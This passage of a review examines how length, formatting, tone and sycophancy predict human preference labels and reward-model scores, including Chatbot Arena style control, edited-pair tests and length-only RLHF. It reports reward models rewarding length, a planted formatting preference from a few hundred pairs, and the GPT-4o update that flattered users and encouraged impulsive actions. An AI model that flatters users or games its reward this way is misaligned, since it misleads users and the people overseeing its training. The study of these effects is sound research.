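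Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, which removes differences in model strength. The first-turn feature weights correctly predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs. A regression that also used model identity did so in 65.8% of first-turn pairs, where the answers came from different models. The weight on length fell to 1.84 points for same-model pairs. Some of that fall would occur even if people's preference for length stayed the same, because two answers from one model tend to be more alike.

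UltraFeedback is evidence that model strength isn't the whole explanation. Its two versions draw on the same pool of answers from the same models, but the length rule is right on 57% of pairs in one and 67% in the other. The difference must come from how GPT-4's scores were turned into labels and how the pairs were chosen.

Unequal model strength therefore probably inflates the MT-Bench figure without fully explaining it. A direct test would compare the length rule with a rule that always picks the stronger model's answer, using the same MT-Bench pairs. Developers often collect labels on pairs of answers from the model they are training. A length rule that works because length identifies GPT-4's answers would not help with those pairs, so 54.8% is a better guide to how well surface features predict people's choices there.

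People also differ in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues estimate an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants, both in units of each person's own rating spread. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer when the other features are equal. These differences were hard to use for prediction with a median of six conversations per person. The most useful personal information, written feedback from a participant's other conversations, improved the ordering of answers by 0.13 percentage points.

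### Adding rule-written labels to human ones

A rule that is right 53% of the time could still be useful if it labels thousands of extra pairs without human annotators. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested this by training reward models on a small set of original labels, then adding pairs labelled by the combined rules, starting with the highest-confidence labels. The table gives the best F1 score in each case before and after adding these pairs.

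| Dataset | Original labels | F1 with these alone | Best F1 with rule-labelled pairs | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 1,051 |
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | no gain | – |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 1,890 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 323 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 16,522 |

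On HH-RLHF, doubling the human labels raised the score only from 53.1 to 53.8, and adding 1,051 rule-labelled pairs instead raised it slightly more. But with 14,472 human labels the score was 59.5, and no amount of rule-labelled data improved on that. On UltraFeedback, adding 21,242 rule-labelled pairs to 2,419 original labels lowered the score from 61.3 to 59.3.

This pattern makes sense if a reward model can learn from the rules only what it hasn't already learned from the original labels. A model trained on 1,448 human labels is about as accurate as the rules. A model trained on ten times as many is much more accurate than the rules, and the extra pairs mostly add errors.

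MT-Bench differs from the other datasets in both the size of the gain and the number of pairs that produced it. For this test, Hauptvogel and colleagues generated new answers with two models of equal size, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and labelled them with the rules. The reward model trained on the original 989 labels was hardly better than the length rule, so there was plenty of room to improve. However, the evaluation set had only 386 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and picking the best of several runs on that set inflates the gain. The same selection affects the small HH-RLHF gain.

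### Letting the data suggest the features

Hand-written rules cover only the patterns that somebody thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a method that first extracts features from the answers and then checks which ones predict the label.

The researchers first used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, on the differences. They allowed 32 features per dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

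For each feature, GPT-5 then read five pairs of answers in which the feature was strongly active and described in plain language what set the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then read only the description and marked which answer fitted it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the description if these marks correlated with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

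The last step is a regression that estimates how each feature relates to the choice:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ measures how much more the first answer shows feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight $\beta_j$ therefore describes what feature $j$ predicts among pairs with the same length difference.

The researchers predicted labels from all 32 features together and compared the result with a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They measured both by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives the first answer a higher score in a random pair where the first answer won than in a random pair where it lost. Random guessing gives 0.5.

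| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Features' above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (votes by website users) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (questions about values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

A few readable features capture 67% of the reward model's predictive gain, but many of them describe content, so the 67% is not the share captured by surface features alone. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often, and those with actionable steps win 17 points more often. On HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question win 14 points less often. Someone has to read an answer to identify these features, and the published AUC doesn't separate their contribution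 from that of formatting.

The choice of prompts also favours simple explanations of people's preferences. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. On those questions, the features would presumably capture less of what a good reward model learns.

Even among the remaining prompts, this approach works poorly on HH-RLHF. A linear predictor with all 1,536 numbers reaches an AUC of 0.647. Letting it combine information about the prompt with information about the answer raises that to 0.674, still far below the reward model. Whether an HH-RLHF answer is good seems to depend more on what the person asked.

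On Chatbot Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text win 19 points more often at equal length. Refusals win 31 points less often, the largest difference for any feature there. Many of the refused requests were for sexual or otherwise unsafe material, and voters usually preferred the model that complied. Among HH-RLHF annotators, however, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than refusals.

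Other preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters like an informal tone, which is the most strongly disliked feature on PRISM. A critical stance helps on Reddit but hurts on Community Alignment. A prior based on these features could favor the wrong answers for a new group of raters, and developers would need some human labels to find out.

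Structured formatting is a more dependable predictor, since raters tended to prefer it in every dataset. On Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points, though an estimated 18% of annotators there prefer paragraphs. Learning an annotator's preference between the two from 16 of their conversations raised the AUC for predicting their other choices by about 0.01.

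Features that affect few pairs can also have large effects on a trained model. A reward model trained on the original Chatbot Arena labels scored 8.9% on a safety test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the resulting model scored 46.2%, with no loss in general performance.

### A surprisingly large gain on HH-RLHF

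In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models to predict HH-RLHF's labels from text, then gave each model four extra numbers per answer: its length, a toxicity score, a refusal indicator, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. Every model improved. The best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84, and its accuracy from 72% to 83%.

| Input to the best model | AUC | Accuracy |
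|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal indicator | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity score | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Only length is a surface feature in the strict sense, and it adds 0.03 to the AUC. More puzzlingly, none of the four features differs much between chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers are 2.87 words longer on average, and the distributions of similarity to the prompt are almost identical. The refusal indicator is positive for 72–73% of answers in both groups. That rate is strangely high for a dataset with so many ordinary requests, which suggests that the indicator detects something other than refusals.

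The rise from 72% to 83% is large enough that it needs replication before anyone relies on it. By the bound in the previous section, it corresponds to about 0.2 bits per label, several times what length supplied on the helpfulness part. An accuracy of 83% is also near the top of the 73–84% range for the ceiling implied by how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed, although HH-RLHF had different annotators. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions. In principle, a feature such as refusal could help in context despite having no average effect, because a refusal may be the better answer to a dangerous request and the worse one to a harmless request. But the text-only model's input already included the refusal, the request and any toxic words.

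The text-only result, with 72% accuracy, is a more useful benchmark. Hauptvogel and colleagues' combined rules reach 53%, which is 14% of the text-only result's margin above chance and about 2% of its information in bits. Simple surface rules could therefore have replaced very little of what the crowdworkers supplied on HH-RLHF.

### Style control on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, which gives each model one strength score. In 2024, its operators began publishing a second ranking with "style control", an adjustment for the form of the answers.

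LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the regression. It adds four style terms to the difference in strength between models A and B:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k s_k\Big), \qquad s_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

The features $f_k$ are the length of each answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of headers, lists and bold elements it contains. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one. The regression estimates strengths and style weights together, so if a model wins mainly because its answers are long, part of its score is attributed to length instead of strength.

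| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer that is one unit longer has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. Typical length gaps are smaller, and if they follow a bell curve, choosing the longer answer would be right about 55% of the time, also between equal models. That gives roughly 0.01 bits of information per vote. Because the regression already accounts for the models' average strength, this is further evidence that length helps predict votes beyond indicating which model is better.

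Adding length to the regression shrinks the weights on lists and bold text by more than half. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so the formatting weights include some of the effect of length when length is left out. With all four features included, leading by one unit on lists, headers and bold text together raises an answer's chance of being chosen by less than two percentage points.

That seems to conflict with the 19 points for formatting in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which also used Chatbot Arena votes and controlled for length. One important difference is that its regression had no term for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more headings and lists, their general quality makes formatting look more valuable than it is. The two analyses also used different votes, prompts and definitions of formatting, so model strength may not explain the whole gap.

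Small weights can still move a model several places when scores are close together, as these examples from August 2024 illustrate.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
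| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of hard prompts, adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for first. The leader kept its place on both lists. Large differences between models' strengths remained after the adjustment, whereas the strengths would have become similar if voters had responded to style alone.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Length kept almost the same weight, at 0.238. The weight on emojis was close to zero, and the tone weights ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

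The raw win rates show larger differences by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these figures don't account for some models writing more cheerfully than others. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65% of votes. The researchers suggest this happens when users ask the chatbot to insult them, so a harsh answer follows their instructions.

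*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's description of the method on Arena's site, still lists the original four features. Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, Markdown formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) set a precedent by correcting for answer length on a leaderboard where GPT-4 is the judge. The original AlpacaEval left length and style uncorrected because its developers had found similar biases in humans. This is reasonable for predicting human votes, since a bias the judge shares with humans makes it more accurate, but it becomes a problem once model developers can raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

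### Fluency

Fluency is the least tested of the common surface priors. A natural measure is the average log-probability that a base model, meaning a language model with pretraining only, gives to each token of an answer:

$$\text{fluency}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The corresponding rule would choose the answer with the higher average. Few studies have tested this rule against human preference labels, and none in this section did, so the available evidence comes from rough substitutes. As noted earlier, word rarity gave very little information about which answer people preferred in SHP. Hauptvogel and colleagues' readability rule, which favoured text that is harder to read, picked the preferred answer in 53–60% of pairs.

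Raters seem to punish obvious defects. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues counted answers that broke off, repeated themselves or invented the user's next message. Answers that were one standard deviation freer of these faults scored 1.58 points higher, less than a third of the corresponding difference for length. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

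Base-model likelihood probably predicts little about which answer people choose in current datasets. Modern models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so two answers seldom differ much in fluency. Repetitive or formulaic text can also be highly probable without being good writing. Likelihood depends on the prompt too, and an answer that addresses the question will often be more probable than one that ignores it. A test would therefore need to separate fluency from relevance, which a base model has learned as part of its general knowledge.

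### Correlation and cause

All of this evidence is correlational, but that is enough for a developer who wants to know how many labels a length rule could have predicted. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the raters chose the winning answers for their length, their extra facts or the model that wrote them.

Longer answers can win more votes without raters valuing length itself. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model works through its steps before answering, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be correct. A regression without a measure of correctness attributes to length the votes that answers won by being correct, and style control then removes some of the model's real ability from its score. Testing whether people reward length itself requires changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

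A correlation of this kind can also mislead a reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* gives an example from Community Alignment, where annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, though three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The rejected answers often raised the subject unprompted. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice on renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to mark down environmental advice in general, even when a user asks how to reduce their home's emissions.

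## What happens when only length, format or tone is changed

To test whether people prefer length itself or something that usually comes with it, researchers can lengthen an answer without changing its substance and ask people to choose between the two versions. They can test format the same way by turning the answer into a list. If people consistently choose one version, the edit is the reason. Researchers can also score both versions with a reward model and check whether the scores match people's choices.

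### Five features, one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) and vagueness (many general statements instead of a few specific ones). They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. They didn't compare the first rewrite with the original because a model asked to lengthen an answer, for example, may also polish its wording. Any general polish should appear in both rewrites.

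For each feature, the researchers had three people judge each of 100 pairs and took the majority judgment. They hired the judges for four features through Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. For vagueness, where the questions were about language-processing research, three of the researchers judged the pairs. The team then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

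| What the edit adds | People choosing the edited answer | Reward models scoring it higher | Reward models contradicting the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% |
| Lists | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | much less than the reward models | about 61% | over 50% |

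Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. They matched most often on lists. On length, people usually preferred the shorter version, while the reward models usually scored the longer one higher. On jargon, the reward models did no better than chance. Picking the jargon version at random on 47.5% of pairs would have differed from people's choices about 49% of the time.

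Some of the conflict is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, about what random choices would produce (71–75%, depending on how ties count). The majority's choice on any single length pair is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer. The overall rates are more reliable, because each has a standard error of about five points, much smaller than the gap between 33.7% and 60.1%. Agreement on vagueness was 85.7%, so the conflicts there are better evidence of a real difference.

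The edits also sometimes change more than intended. One short answer gives three benefits of exercise in ten words. The longer version adds jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, and its prose is much stiffer. Someone who rejects it may dislike the prose rather than the length. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models with similar edits, uses automatic checks to catch some of these problems. It discards an edit that shares too few words with the original or, in some subject areas, changes the numbers.

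### Comparing the scores with the training labels

The people in this experiment hadn't labelled the Skywork data, so the original labellers might have had different tastes. Skywork also combines several datasets, and not all of their labels come from humans. To see what the reward models could have learned from the labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon.

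The mismatch between people and reward models is clearest for length. The new raters tended to vote against longer answers, and the correlation between length and being chosen was about the same in the training pairs. The reward models still scored the longer version higher on 60.1% of edited pairs. Across all five features, the average correlation with the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

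For lists, the rise from 65.5% in the training pairs to 89.5% on edited pairs is weaker evidence of exaggeration. A reward model ranks the higher-scoring answer first however small the difference, so a bonus of 0.01 points for lists would make it rank the list first in every pair of otherwise identical answers. Edited pairs therefore show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and how consistently, but not how much it matters compared with accuracy or relevance. People also chose lists about 90% of the time when nothing else differed.

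### A few hundred pairs can implant a preference

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used edits to trace a formatting preference from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. They first tested existing models on pairs made up of an answer and a copy with its formatting removed, using 200 pairs for each kind of formatting. The training data of one reward model, FsfairX, was only slightly tilted against emojis, which appeared in 0.49% of the chosen answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones, yet FsfairX scored the emoji version higher in only 15% of the edited pairs.

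The researchers then created an imbalance themselves. They started with UltraFeedback pairs labelled by GPT-4's ratings and removed every answer that contained the formatting in question. They added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it, then trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Share of added pairs | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
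|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. The rule "pick the answer with the list" makes no prediction for more than 99% of the pairs, so it could supply at most 0.007 bits per label across the whole dataset. The reward model scored the list version higher in more than three quarters of the edited pairs, even though lists would explain almost nothing about these labels by the measures in the earlier sections.

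The effect was easy to produce because no other training pair had a list in its losing response. Ordinary datasets include many such pairs, which should weaken the effect. The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had also already had preference training, which may explain why it slightly favoured bold text before the researchers added any.

### How training makes the preference stronger

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model trained on both kinds of added pairs. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

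Training the policy can have a larger effect. Under the exact solution given in the first section, a fixed reward bonus $b$ for lists multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow 2.7 times, enough to raise lists from 27% of answers to 50%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves more generally that a trait becomes more common exactly when the average exponentiated reward is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it.

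In each round of iterative DPO, the policy generates new answers, the reward model labels them, and the policy is updated before the next round, so the bonus can affect training each time. Zhang and colleagues compared this with one-round DPO and PPO, using the same reward model and the same number of reward queries.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length |
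|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SFT only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

The researchers didn't run iterative DPO with a reward model trained without the added pairs, so it is unclear how much of this rise came from those pairs. Some of the same researchers had earlier used this method with ordinary preference data, and the resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of answers. Existing datasets can evidently produce the same habit without anyone adding pairs to cause it. The win rates are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version in 89.5% of the edited pairs.

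To measure what human labels add, it is safer to test a surface prior on the labels themselves than on a reward model's scores. Length and formatting often explain more of the scores than of the labels, so relying on the scores would overstate what the prior could have supplied. On WebGPT, as noted earlier, length was tied much more closely to the reward than to the labels.

### Training against shortcuts

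Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with more edited pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. After further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, the models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

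Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where conflict fell by about 23 and 17 points. The changes for length (down 3.4 points), lists (up 4.7) and sycophancy (up 3.8) were well within the margin of error. The method always trains the reward model to penalize a feature, which is a poor fit for lists because people like them.

Developers can also overcorrect for a reward model's preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct answer of about 170 words and then with a correct answer of about 480 words. An older model ranked the correct answer first more often when that answer was long. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, ranked it first less often when it was long, and sometimes placed a concise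 wrong answer above a wordy correct one. How a reward model scores long answers can therefore depend on its developers' corrections as well as on the labellers' preferences.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tackle several shortcuts at once by changing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

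Each $\Phi_j$ measures one possible shortcut, such as length or sycophancy. $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers are alike on these measures and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting $K$ raises the loss on pairs whose answers are alike, so training puts more weight on pairs where a shortcut can't predict which answer is preferred. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and a shortcut across a batch of answers. The settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control the strength of each part.

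With Llama 3 8B as the base, this method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model. On a harder test, RM-Bench, the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were all close to zero, but style evidently still decided many individual pairs. The model picked the better answer 90.6% of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, and only 46.9% when the worse answer did.

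The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a shortcut. Besides length and sycophancy, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers for creativity and helpfulness, which most people would want a reward model to reward.

### Is style noise?

Lambert argues that the way an answer presents information is part of its value, just as a good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, so he doesn't think RLHF should be dismissed as "just style". He argues that RLHF would be worth something even if it only made models more fun to use. Lambert attributes the high Chatbot Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models to a more succinct and clever personality than their rivals had. Starling Beta rose ten places on Arena after preference training, and Lambert thinks its longer answers actually helped the raters.

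The edited pairs support part of this argument. People chose the list about nine times in ten when the content was meant to be the same, probably because they found it easier to read. Lambert also accepts that developers can overdo it. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

Style does more harm when it changes how people judge the substance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. Because the models generated a new answer for each tone, the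 content changed along with the tone. The researchers' own error check partly makes up for that.

Reward models can have the same fault. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy in ranking them above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without doubt.

A preference for lists and a preference for confidence need different treatment. People who prefer a list usually want the list itself, but people who prefer a confident answer often want a correct one and take the confidence as evidence that the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the label records a choice they would probably take back after checking the facts.

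A style preference can be genuine whether or not human labels were needed to find it. People seem to genuinely like lists, but a one-line rule could have predicted that. Their dislike of padding and jargon is also a matter of style, and the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test often got it wrong.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began rolling it back three days later because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

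The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The ratings also differ from preference labels because each applies to a single answer rather than a choice between two.

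The ratings carried some information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In tests before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, so training on user approval had apparently produced a model that users approved of, at least at first. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would have measured immediate approval more precisely, without showing whether the answers were good for users.

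Votes between pairs of answers also favour flattery to some extent. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 50,769 votes collected up to June 2026, using language models to score the features of each conversation. After adjusting for the strength of the competing models, it finds that being one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal multiplied the odds of winning by 1.28. Being one standard deviation more sycophantic multiplied them by 1.12, or by 1.33 without the adjustment. A reward model trained on the votes makes no such adjustment, so it could learn the larger effect. Prolific sells access to human raters and has an interest in showing that their votes are useful, but this result is partly evidence against their usefulness.

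Before the release, several of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable user data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

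## Training with length as the only reward

If a reward model has mostly learned to favor length, a program that only counts tokens should train nearly as good a policy. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training policies with length as the only reward. A simulated judge preferred these policies to the SFT starting points about as often as it preferred policies trained with ordinary reward models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites this work as the clearest precedent for a quality gain that is mostly a length gain.

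Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, an early language model from Meta, and the three datasets on which they had tested the length rule: WebGPT (19,600 pairs), Stack (100,000) and RLCD (40,000). Only WebGPT has labels from hired annotators. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps. A set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, with no human judges, compared the trained policies' answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

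PPO increased the average answer length on all three datasets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added several sentences of explanation, including a false claim that the two metals repel each other magnetically. The change in length alone therefore doesn't show what PPO improved.

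### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues estimated how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. They sorted all the answers into bins 20 tokens wide, then subtracted the SFT model's average reward in each bin from the PPO model's. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\text{ PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\text{ SFT}}\right)$$

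Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ from both models together, and $N$ is the total. Dividing NRG by the overall rise in reward gives the share of that rise that length doesn't explain.

Suppose there are only two length bins, and the SFT model's short answers average a reward of 0 while its long ones average 1. It writes 80 short answers and 20 long ones, so its average is 0.2. After PPO, both kinds score 0.1 higher, but the model now writes 20 short answers and 80 long ones, for an average of 0.9. Of the 0.7 gain, only 0.1, or 14%, comes from better scores at the same length.

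| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these shares. Few of the PPO model's answers were as short as the SFT model's, so few bins had enough of both to compare well. Tripling the KL penalty kept the answers to about 120 tokens and made the two models' lengths overlap more, but it also cut the total gain to 0.20. The non-length share may be so high on Stack because the SFT answers were already close to the maximum length, which left PPO little room to raise the reward by writing more.

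The calculation also counts the effects of anything that comes with length, such as extra facts, as effects of length, so the shares may understate what else the policy learned. They are based on the reward model's scores, which may differ from what a judge would prefer.

### A reward that only counts tokens

For the length-only experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula:

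$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is 1 when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. $L$ was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, any answer of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5, whether it is accurate, false or meaningless.

As a baseline without any training, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against ordinary SFT answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

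| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. However, two policies that beat the SFT model equally often may still differ in quality, and Singhal and colleagues didn't compare these two directly.

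### What the reward models had learned

The close tie between length and reward on WebGPT, a correlation of 0.72, also appeared on Stack (0.55) and RLCD (0.67).

To see how this arose, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and tracked the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the models had learned little about them. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether that answer was the chosen or the rejected one. They suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer won, disproportionately influenced training.

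They then tried to remove the pattern by balancing the data. If the chosen answer was more often 20 tokens longer than 20 tokens shorter, they dropped some of the pairs where it was longer until the numbers matched. They did the same for every other length gap.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
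| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
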